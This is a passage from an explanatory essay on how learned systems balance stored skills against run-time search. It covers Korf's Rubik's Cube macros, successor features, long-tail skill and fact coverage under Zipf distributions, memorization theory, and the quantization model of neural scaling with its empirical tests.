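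The library grows with the sum of the cases, while the number of tasks grows with their product. The count of skill sequences shows the same effect, but here every combination corresponds to a real position, and the table solves all of them. Together, the lookups supply exactly the 21.8 bits needed to solve a random position of the small Cube, with 4.4 bits from the first lookup and 2.6 from the sixth. Choosing a macro only requires checking where the next piece is.

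The search takes place beforehand, while the program is learning. Korf's program could find all the macros it needed in a single search from the solved state. In the toy model's terms, the optimization happens during training, and a modest amount is enough for millions of tasks.

The drawback is longer solutions. In an earlier paper, *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, Korf (1982) reported that the learned strategies needed no more moves than the ones people used. But strategies of this kind typically take 50 to 100 moves on the standard Cube, while 20 are enough for any position. The table places one piece at a time, so it cannot produce a shorter route that would place several together.

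A larger table can shorten the solutions. In *Towards Automated Discovery of God-Like Folk Algorithms for Rubik's Cube*, Katz and Tahir describe a procedure that looks for tables that trade off few rules against short solutions. At one extreme, a table could store the best move for each of the 3.7 million positions of the small Cube. It would always give the shortest solution, but no rule would be reused across positions. A small library can therefore handle every case but take more steps than necessary, and how much that matters depends on how undesirable the extra steps are.

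Korf's method works because of a property called *operator decomposability*, which means that a move's effect on one part of the puzzle depends only on a limited set of other parts. On the Cube, a piece's position after a turn depends only on its position before the turn. A weaker version, *serial decomposability*, is also sufficient and requires an order in which the effect on each part depends only on that part and the ones before it. In the eight puzzle, where numbered tiles slide into an empty square, a tile's movement depends on the position of the empty square, so the solver deals with the empty square first. Chess has no comparable order, because whether a rook can cross the board depends on every piece in its way, and the opponent can disrupt any fixed sequence of moves.

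*Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that deciding whether a problem has this structure is PSPACE-complete when the problem has a finite number of variables and values, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. People therefore can't expect a general test for determining in advance which sets of tasks a small library will cover. A training process may still find reusable skills where they exist, since it can try them without first proving that they will work.

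### Recombining policies for new goals

Macros let one library reach a fixed goal from many starting points. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a comparable result for many goals in the same environment. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) introduced this result as *generalized policy improvement*.

The method requires that every task's reward be a weighted sum of the same features:

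reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The features φ record what happens at each step, such as whether the agent picks up a red or a blue object. The weights w define the task. With weights of +1 for red and −1 for blue, for example, the task is to collect red objects and avoid blue ones.

For each stored policy, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect if it takes an action and then follows that policy, with later amounts counting for less. These totals are the policy's *successor features*. When a new task arrives, the agent multiplies them by the task's weights to score each combination of action and policy. It takes the action with the highest score and repeats the calculation at the next step.

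Suppose an agent has one policy for collecting red objects and another for collecting blue ones. At a junction, it expects 4 red and 2 blue objects if it turns left and follows the red policy, or 1 red and 6 blue if it turns right and follows the blue policy. If both colours are worth +1, turning right scores 7 and turning left scores 6. If blue is instead worth −1, turning left scores 2 and turning right scores −5. The agent can handle both tasks without further training.

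If the successor features are accurate, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy from every starting point. It could always continue with the policy that gave the highest score, and it switches only when another option scores at least as well. But its behaviour may still be worse than the best possible. For example, another route might offer 3 red objects and no blue ones, worth 3 when blue counts as −1. Neither stored policy learned to avoid anything, so the agent may miss that route and score only 2.

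Barreto and colleagues also limit how large this shortfall can be. If the library contains the best policy for some task with weights w′, then for a new task with weights w:

shortfall ≤ 2 × φ_max × ‖w − w′‖ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here φ_max is the greatest possible length of the feature vector at any step, ‖w − w′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Reusing old policies therefore loses little performance on a new task close to an old one. But covering every task this way takes a very large number of policies when there are many features. If the library stores one policy for each point on a regular grid over ten weights, halving the spacing multiplies the number of policies by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

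A careful choice of policies can do much better than this worst case. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2022) propose a set of *independent policies*, each of which pursues one feature without picking up the others, so ten features would need about ten policies. Under certain assumptions about the environment, this set performs well on every task in the family. In the example, the agent would store "collect red and avoid blue" and "collect blue and avoid red". It would then have a suitable policy when blue is harmful, and could switch between the two when both colours are valuable.

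The weighted-sum condition excludes many ordinary goals. "Collect a red object and then a blue one" depends on order, so a running count of each colour can't express it unless the features also record what the agent has already collected. Any N tasks can meet the condition if each task's reward becomes its own feature, but then there are N features and the agent saves nothing. The method helps only when a few features describe many goals and actions have the same effects whatever the goal.

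Unlike Korf's table, this method compares alternatives at run time. With ten policies and four possible actions, the agent calculates 40 scores at every step and chooses an action according to the task's weights. That counts as search, but a very shallow one, because the stored policies already account for later steps.

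## Rare tasks: how large a library must grow

Korf's table had to solve every position of the Cube, and the counts of skill combinations gave every task the same weight. Real demand is much less even. People ask a language model to tidy up an email far more often than to scan a line of Latin verse. This helps a library because a few common skills cover many requests, but it also leaves many skills that are each needed very rarely.

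### How much demand a library covers

Suppose tasks call for the skill of rank k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is greater than 0. This is a Zipf distribution with exponent s = α + 1. A library of the n most common skills leaves out everything from rank n + 1 onwards. The frequencies of the missing skills add up to roughly the area under the curve beyond n, which is n^(−α)/α. Dividing by the total for all skills, which is a constant, gives

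uncovered share ≈ C × n^(−α)

C is about 0.81 for α = 0.4 and 0.95 for α = 0.083. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets α to 0.4 for a toy task, and reports 0.083 as the measured rate at which loss falls with size in Pythia, a family of language models. Using 0.083 for skill frequencies assumes that the paper's theory, which derives a law for loss from coverage, is right.

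| Skills in the library | Demand covered, α = 0.4 | Demand covered, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 70% |

To halve the uncovered share, the library has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). That is about 5.7 at α = 0.4 and about 4,200 at α = 0.083.

A small library can therefore meet most of the demand, but covering the rarest tasks takes a much larger one. At α = 0.4, about 1,000 skills cover 95% of demand, but covering 99% takes about 58,000. At α = 0.083, covering even 90% would take about 600 billion skills, more than three times the number of weights in GPT-3.

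The larger figures depend on the assumption that the list of skills never ends. If it stopped at a million, the top 10,000 would cover about 80% of demand at α = 0.083, instead of 56%. The library could also be smaller than the size calculated from the formula if the frequencies of very rare skills fell off as steeply as those of very rare words.

Tasks that combine skills are harder to cover because they fail if any skill is missing. If a task needs three skills and they are independent, a library that covers 95% of calls for single skills can handle only 86% of such tasks. Raising the share of these tasks it can handle to 95% takes about 15,500 skills instead of about 1,000 at α = 0.4.

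A model also has to encounter a skill before it can store it. Dębowski (2026), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives *Heaps' law* from Zipf's law under broad assumptions. Under Heaps' law, the number of different items in a text grows in proportion to the text's length raised to the power 1/s, where s is the Zipf exponent. If skills behaved the same way, ten times as much training data would contain 5.2 times as many different skills at α = 0.4 and 8.4 times as many at α = 0.083.

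### Average and worst-case performance

Whether rare tasks matter depends on the objective. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model maximized the performance guaranteed on every task instance, so a task that comes up once in a billion cases counted as much as the most common one. If there is no end to the rare tasks, no finite library can guarantee anything under that objective. Ordinary training instead minimizes average loss. If each task is scored between 0 and 1, failing completely at one that makes up a thousandth of the data lowers the average score by at most a thousandth of a point.

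Raising the share of skill calls that a library must cover from 90% to 95% can reverse the balance between search and skills. In the earlier illustration, with a budget of 10,000 bits and three skills per task, search used the whole budget once the library reached 600 skills. At α = 0.4, covering 90% of calls takes about 184 skills, and each task would get about 31 bits from search and 148 from skills. Covering 95% takes about 1,040 skills, so the whole budget goes to search. However, the toy model tunes all its skills equally, and there is no reason for a real training process to do the same. It could tune the common skills well and leave the rest to search.

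Average loss also determines the order in which a network learns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks with power-law frequencies. Each task consisted of features of decreasing size, where size means how much of the correct answer a feature accounts for. They proved that a network with room for W features does best on average by keeping the W features with the highest utility:

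utility = frequency of the task × size of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 1%, and each has features of size 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying size by frequency gives the common task's first three features utilities of 0.1, 0.025 and 0.011. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.01, so a network with room for three features learns nothing about the rare task. A network therefore learns a rare skill only once it has room for the finer details of common ones.

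The narrow networks could have learned any of the tasks on its own, and training up to ten times longer did not help. To find out why, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so they retained their progress on the rare task and added to it with the next batch. The researchers then inserted new tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

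### Rare facts

Knowledge is hard to reuse across factual questions, because knowing where one poet was born doesn't help with another. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that supported each answer, such as those mentioning both Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

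People given the relevant background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which is good evidence that those documents caused the earlier success.

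Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, a model would need an estimated 10¹⁸ parameters or more to match human accuracy on rare questions. Putting a relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt was easier, and it helped most with rare facts. The rare facts are then stored outside the model, which needs only the common skill of finding an answer in a passage.

The extrapolation has not been a good guide to what models can store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

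Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Written reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Larger models improved mainly by storing more facts. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors came from failed recall.

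For these facts, then, much of the difficulty has moved from learning an entry to finding it. Models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. Run-time computation thus helps a model use its library, though the model needn't compare candidate answers to do this. Even the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia is fairly prominent, so the study doesn't show that models have stored much rarer facts.

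Other recent tests also show a gap, and its size depends heavily on what counts as success. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), models wrote longer texts about entities of different popularity. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones, while the Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular entities as on rare ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 questions about obscure facts that can have more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave no verified answer only 2.19–2.65% of the time. However, the best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters gave every verified answer for only 52% of questions, and those with fewer than 10 billion averaged 5%.

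### Rare versions of familiar tasks

Tests of factual recall measure how well a model learns separate facts. To test whether skills carry over, researchers can change a familiar task slightly, so that the new version is rare but no harder. In one such test, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 decoded an example sentence correctly with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced a fluent, unrelated sentence.

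Pig Latin, a children's word game that rearranges the sounds of English words, showed the same effect. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version and 23% into a rare one. It could also convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but it got the same input wrong when the task was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

If GPT-4 had decoded ciphers by combining counting with knowledge of the alphabet, a shift of 12 letters should have been about as easy as a shift of 13. The failures suggest that it relied at least partly on separate entries for the common shifts. With the same cipher, GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was unlikely. A stored skill can therefore work much worse on rare material than on common material.

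A year later, the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare versions nearly disappeared on the original tests. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But it used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms and the rare cipher than for their common versions. The other three pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens.

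The accuracy gap returned on harder examples. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. These models are now well out of date, so the change between them is more informative than the percentages. It suggests that a model can work out a rare version step by step from common skills, using extra computation at run time instead of storing another entry.

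*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether grammatical rules carry over to rare words by pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and varying how common the words are. Measured by which sentence seven models assigned a higher probability, average accuracy on one passive construction fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest, while accuracy on a construction with "there" as its subject rose from 86.0% to 88.6%. But when six models were asked for a yes-or-no judgement, average accuracy on the "there" construction fell from 88.5% to 76.1%. The rules carry over to rare words to some extent, but how well depends on the rule and how it is measured.

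### When a long tail requires memorization

A learner can't always cover rare cases with general rules. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) worked out when it has to memorize them. He modeled the data as coming from many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, with some subpopulations appearing only once among D training examples. By his definition, a learner memorizes an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it.

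Memorizing a single example helps if its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/D, because similar cases are then likely to come up again. It achieves almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. A learner with only one example from a subpopulation can't tell how rare that subpopulation is, so it has to memorize both kinds of example or risk missing the useful ones.

In the simplest version of the model, where labels contain no errors, each example that appears once and that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

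τ₁ = E[q²(1 − q)^(D−1)] ÷ E[q(1 − q)^(D−1)]

Here q is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over all subpopulations. The ratio is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and a Zipf distribution with s = 1. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/D. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%. A learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

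Ignoring examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation adds almost no error if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/D. For instance, if there is a wide gap around 1/D and the rare subpopulations all have frequencies of at most 1/(2D²), ignoring these examples adds at most 1/D to the error. A long tail therefore makes memorization necessary only if a considerable part of the data comes from subpopulations just common enough to appear again.

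Later experiments support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from image datasets made the resulting models noticeably less accurate. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar evidence from language tasks.

The theorem also requires that the learner can't predict the label from the rest of the data. A poet's birthplace meets this condition, but a message encoded with a shift of 12 doesn't if the learner has a general rule for shifting letters. Feldman's result therefore supports a large library only for rare tasks that shared skills don't cover.

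### Stored answers and learning from context

A network can also handle a rare case without storing anything about it, if the prompt contains the necessary information. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how this ability depends on the frequencies in the training data. They gave a transformer eight labelled handwritten characters, then another character to label.

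They then tested two abilities separately. To test in-weights learning, they used a last character that had its usual label but did not appear among the eight examples, so the network had to remember the label from training. To test in-context learning, they used new characters with random labels, so the network could succeed only by using the examples.

In most of their experiments, networks that were better at in-context learning were worse at in-weights learning. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With longer training, a network that had begun by using the context could come to rely on its weights instead.

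Chan and colleagues next varied the exponent of a Zipf distribution over 12,800 classes. When all classes were equally common, the network learned only from context. With a strong skew, it memorized the common classes and lost the ability to use the examples in its context. At an exponent of 1, it did both well. Their exponent corresponds to α + 1, so an exponent of 1 means α = 0, an even heavier tail than those in the table. They cautioned that the best value may differ for other training set-ups.

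The network's accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance for every exponent, so it never memorized them. But at an exponent of 1, it could label characters it had never seen if the prompt included examples. It had stored answers for the common classes and learned a general method it could use for the rest, so it could succeed even without a stored answer.

This division fits the trade-off between loss and complexity that *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* later described. Memorizing a rare class adds about as much complexity as memorizing a common one but improves far fewer predictions. The general method, matching a new image to a labelled one, could be a fixed skill that works for thousands of classes rather than a form of search.

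### New skills or new combinations

The coverage formula adds one library entry for every rare item. This count is right if each item is a new skill, but far too high if rare items are new combinations of common skills. The shape of the distribution doesn't show which case applies, because very different processes can produce a Zipf distribution. Dębowski notes that Zipf's law has no single explanation. Proposed explanations include random typing, the tendency of common words to attract further use, and possible links with game theory and meaning.

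If a monkey presses 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, the rare words it types are all combinations of the same letters. Each long word is rarer than any short one, but there are far more long words, so word frequencies approximately follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1.012, or α ≈ 0.012. If a library needed a separate entry for every word, halving the uncovered share would take about 10²⁶ times as many entries. Yet 26 letters are enough to spell every word, as long as something specifies which letters to use and in what order.

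Dębowski also describes an artificial text with the opposite property, called a *Santa Fe process*. Each statement picks an item from an endless list, with Zipf-distributed frequencies, and reports whether that item is a 0 or a 1. Independent coin flips decide all the values in advance, so knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. A model of this text has to store each value separately, and the coverage formula correctly gives the number it needs.

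Real tasks can mix the two. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025), networks were trained to output the sum of three images' labels. Ten training images were unfamiliar characters that each appeared exactly once. The test sums included two of these characters together, which no training sum did. Two networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but one that processed each image separately and then added the results had a test loss of 0.18, while one that mixed the images together from its first layer had a loss of 23.

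The successful network had memorized each rare image and used a common skill, addition, to combine them. Strong weight decay made its memory of the rare images slightly worse, raising its training loss only from 0.0004 to 0.02, but its test loss on new combinations of them rose from 0.18 to 2.9. These networks were small, and the researchers had built the separation between images into the successful one, whereas larger models have to learn which parts to keep separate.

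## The quantization model: scaling as the steady addition of skills

The coverage formula gives the share of demand that a library of a given size meets, but not how large a library a given network can hold. Michaud and colleagues connected library size to network size to explain scaling laws. They wanted to reconcile two observations about language models: average loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. According to their *quantization model*, a network learns in indivisible pieces, and the smooth curve is the average of a very large number of small jumps.

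They call each piece a *quantum* (plural *quanta*), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network has either learned it or not. A network's library is the set of quanta it has learned.

### From skills to a loss curve

The model consists of three hypotheses. The first is that a problem such as predicting text breaks down into separate quanta, and that a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network has learned everything a smaller one has, plus some rarer quanta. The third is that the quanta have the Zipf frequencies assumed in the coverage formula, so the frequency p_k of the quantum of rank k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

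Suppose each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network with the first n quanta has a loss of a on the predictions they cover and b on all the others. The uncovered share is about C × n^(−α), so

average loss ≈ a + (b − a) × C × n^(−α)

The loss can never fall below *a*, and the excess loss above this floor shrinks as a power of the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions. If rarer quanta start with a higher loss, for example, the curve has a small logarithmic correction but remains close to a power law.

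The next step is to get from quanta to parameters. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, say 10,000, a network with a million weights has room for 100 quanta and one with ten million has room for 1,000. The number of quanta is then proportional to the number of parameters, and

excess loss ∝ parameters^(−α)

Training data limits the library in a different way. Suppose a network can learn a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Of D examples, about D × p_k use the quantum of rank k, so the rarest one the network can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. It follows that n grows in proportion to D^(1/(α+1)), the same rate as in Heaps' law. Substituting this into n^(−α) gives

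excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The exponent for training steps is the same if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, so that a quantum that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as many steps.

More data therefore helps less than more parameters. At α = 0.4, ten times the parameters cuts the excess loss by 60%, while ten times the data cuts it by 48%. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α). Researchers can check this prediction without identifying individual quanta.

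### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested whether the mechanism could work, using an artificial problem called *multitask sparse parity*. The network receives a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own hidden set of three positions among those 100, and the correct answer is whether the number of 1s in them is odd or even. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, and knowing the set for one subtask gives no information about any other. The subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4.

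The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask plateaued, then dropped abruptly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and wider networks and those trained on more data solved more of them. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law.

The exponents matched the theory less well. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. A subtask that came up a tenth as often took about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times. When the researchers varied α, the exponent for parameters was below the prediction for small α and above it for large α. The exponent for data was well above the prediction for small α. They traced this to ending training when the test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some subtasks.

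The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can come from sudden learning, but the researchers built a dataset that satisfies their hypotheses. The dataset also allows no reuse, because every subtask needs its own set of positions. Hubinger and colleagues made the same assumption in the toy model when they divided the tuning budget by N.

### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Natural language is a harder test. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model predicts. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Average loss fell as a power of model size, with the exponent of 0.083 used earlier for skill frequencies. They estimated this exponent from the six smaller models because the largest did not fit the trend.

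The measured token losses did not split into a high group and a low group, as they would if text were like the parity problems and each token's loss depended on whether the model had learned the relevant quantum. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but these tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits.

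The curves for individual tokens varied widely. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these samples *monogenic*, a term from genetics for traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They call these *polygenic*, on the assumption that several quanta each improve the prediction a little. They had derived the scaling law by assuming that every sample was monogenic.

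They also tried to find the quanta. For any token, the gradient shows how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then clustered them by similarity. When they used 400 clusters, many had a recognizable theme. One contained continuations of numbered sequences, whatever the next number was. One cluster from a different model, trained on simple children's stories, contained the commas after opening phrases such as "All of a sudden".

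If the theory is right, the sizes of these clusters should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.083. The measured slope was about −1.24, and the researchers estimated an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This fits the theory, but a slope anywhere from −1.04 to −1.44 would put α between 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes very different libraries. To halve its uncovered share, a library would have to grow about fivefold if α were 0.44 and more than 30 millionfold if α were 0.04. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the parity problems, where the true value was −1.4. The clusters are therefore stronger evidence that small language models have reusable skills than evidence that the frequencies of those skills follow the required law.

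### Gradual improvement and sudden drops

Most tokens improve gradually, which is the obvious objection to the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps.

Even the sharp drops between model sizes could be due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights, because each Pythia size was represented by only one training run. Starting weights may well matter, since they seemed to have some influence on which parity subtasks a network of a given width learned. Training each size many times would show how much the drops vary between seeds. But a smooth average over seeds would not refute the quantization model, because the average would also be smooth if each seed led to abrupt learning at a different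 size. It would be more informative to check whether individual runs fall into two groups, with and without the skill, or spread out evenly between them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised a different objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers jumps from 11% to 35% to 60%. This can't explain the sharp drops in Pythia's loss, because Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on single tokens. But it does weaken the case that a theory of jumps is needed, since some of the sudden abilities that motivated the theory may have developed gradually.

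Skills may be learned in discrete jumps even when the loss curve is smooth, because jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps with a method called POLCA. It splits the changes in a network's weights during training into separate directions and estimates how much movement along each direction changes the loss on each example. It then groups the examples on which movement along a given direction reduced the loss at the same time.

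One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions (hundreds, tens and so on) but did not isolate carrying. In the best of those groups, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In about 36% of the POLCA groups, the breakthrough came after the average loss had levelled off, while the ordinary loss curves showed no breakthroughs that late. In a 40-million-parameter model of Wikipedia text, POLCA found groups for particular grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

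These results answer part of the objection, because a token with a smooth loss curve can depend on several skills that the network learned abruptly. But both models were tiny by current standards, and Kangaslahti and colleagues note that one direction could mix several concepts.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) first trained a network on 64 separate parity problems. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical drop on a single problem. They then built 32 polygenic tasks, each combining its own parity problem with one shared with other tasks. On one of these tasks, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned the task's own part, stayed there for a while, and collapsed when it learned the shared part. With enough such steps, the loss curve for a single task would look like a slope.

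Minniti and colleagues also analysed a small transformer that wrote numbers out in English, turning "123" into "one hundred twenty three". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its training history and built a second model out of them. The second model had 35.7% of the original's parameters and made the same prediction 84.7% of the time. Number names follow a short set of rules, though, and they have not yet tested the approach on ordinary text or large language models.

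The quantization hypothesis is hard to test because it can explain both sharp and gradual drops in the loss on a token. If the loss drops sharply, the token depends on one quantum, and if it falls gradually, the token depends on many. In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis and fell back on a weak version of it. For the size of a library, whether larger networks improve mainly by learning additional things or by doing the same things more precisely matters more than whether quanta are strictly discrete.

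### The Chinchilla exponents and the domino model

The relation between the two exponents looks like a firmer test. The best-known measurements come from Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. The original fit gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close. But researchers later refitted the same results and got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The model would then predict 0.26 for data, and under the model the data exponent should never be larger than the parameter exponent.

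Other measurements don't confirm the prediction either. For training steps, Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 in Pythia, but their theory implies 0.077. They also compared published exponents from many earlier studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Michaud and Tegmark, blame the assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. The assumption makes sense for plain gradient descent, where a skill that comes up a tenth as often has a tenth of the influence on each update. But developers usually train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the updates. When Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a network on two parity problems, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer one took only about twice as long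 to learn.

They explain this with a simpler method, sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. As long as the common skill has the larger gradient, it determines almost all of these directions, and the network makes hardly any progress on the rare one. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient shrinks to almost nothing. The rare skill then determines the directions, and the network learns it at full speed. The network therefore learns the skills one after another, each in the same amount of time.

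In this *domino model*, learning n skills takes time proportional to n, so the exponent for training steps is α, the same as for parameters. This is closer to the refitted Chinchilla figures. But skills are learned strictly one after another only if each is far more common than the next, and in a Zipf distribution this holds at most for the first few. At α = 0.4, the skill of rank 100 comes up only 1.4% more often than that of rank 101. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling. When they trained networks on multitask sparse parity with the best-performing versions of Adam, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions.

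The difference matters most for rare skills. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and α = 0.4, learning a library ten times as large takes 25 times as many training steps. In the domino model, it takes ten times as many. Learning a long tail of rare skills with adaptive training methods may therefore take considerably fewer steps than the original model implies.

### Board games

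Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested these ideas outside language. They trained AlphaZero agents of different sizes on four board games and counted how often each position came up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. Random moves produced a similar distribution, so the pattern comes mainly from how the games branch. Each game has few opening positions and a huge number of later ones, each of them rare, just as the typing monkey has few possible short words and many possible long ones.

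In Connect Four, the networks estimated the value of common positions most accurately, and their errors grew as positions became rarer. The quantization model predicts this pattern, but a conventional search program finds the common positions hardest. These tend to come early in the game, when there are the most possible continuations, and the time such a program needed to solve a position fell exponentially with its frequency rank, counting from the most common. A network that evaluated positions by searching internally would presumably do best near the end of a game, when there is little left to search. These networks behaved more like a library of heuristics that training had refined most for the positions that came up most often. However, they had only three hidden layers, which leaves little room for internal search, and AlphaZero's tree search looked ahead for them.

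The results match the theory only partly. The errors rose gradually with rank, whereas a network with a fixed number of quanta should do well up to some rank and badly beyond it. Neumann and Gros think this is because board positions are not independent quanta. What a network learns about one position can help with many others, which is a form of reuse. The Zipf exponents also correspond to an α between −0.2 and 0, while the quantization model requires a positive α. In Connect Four, they changed the distribution of positions by making the agents' moves more or less random. The scaling exponent changed along with the Zipf exponent, but without the linear relation that the model predicts.

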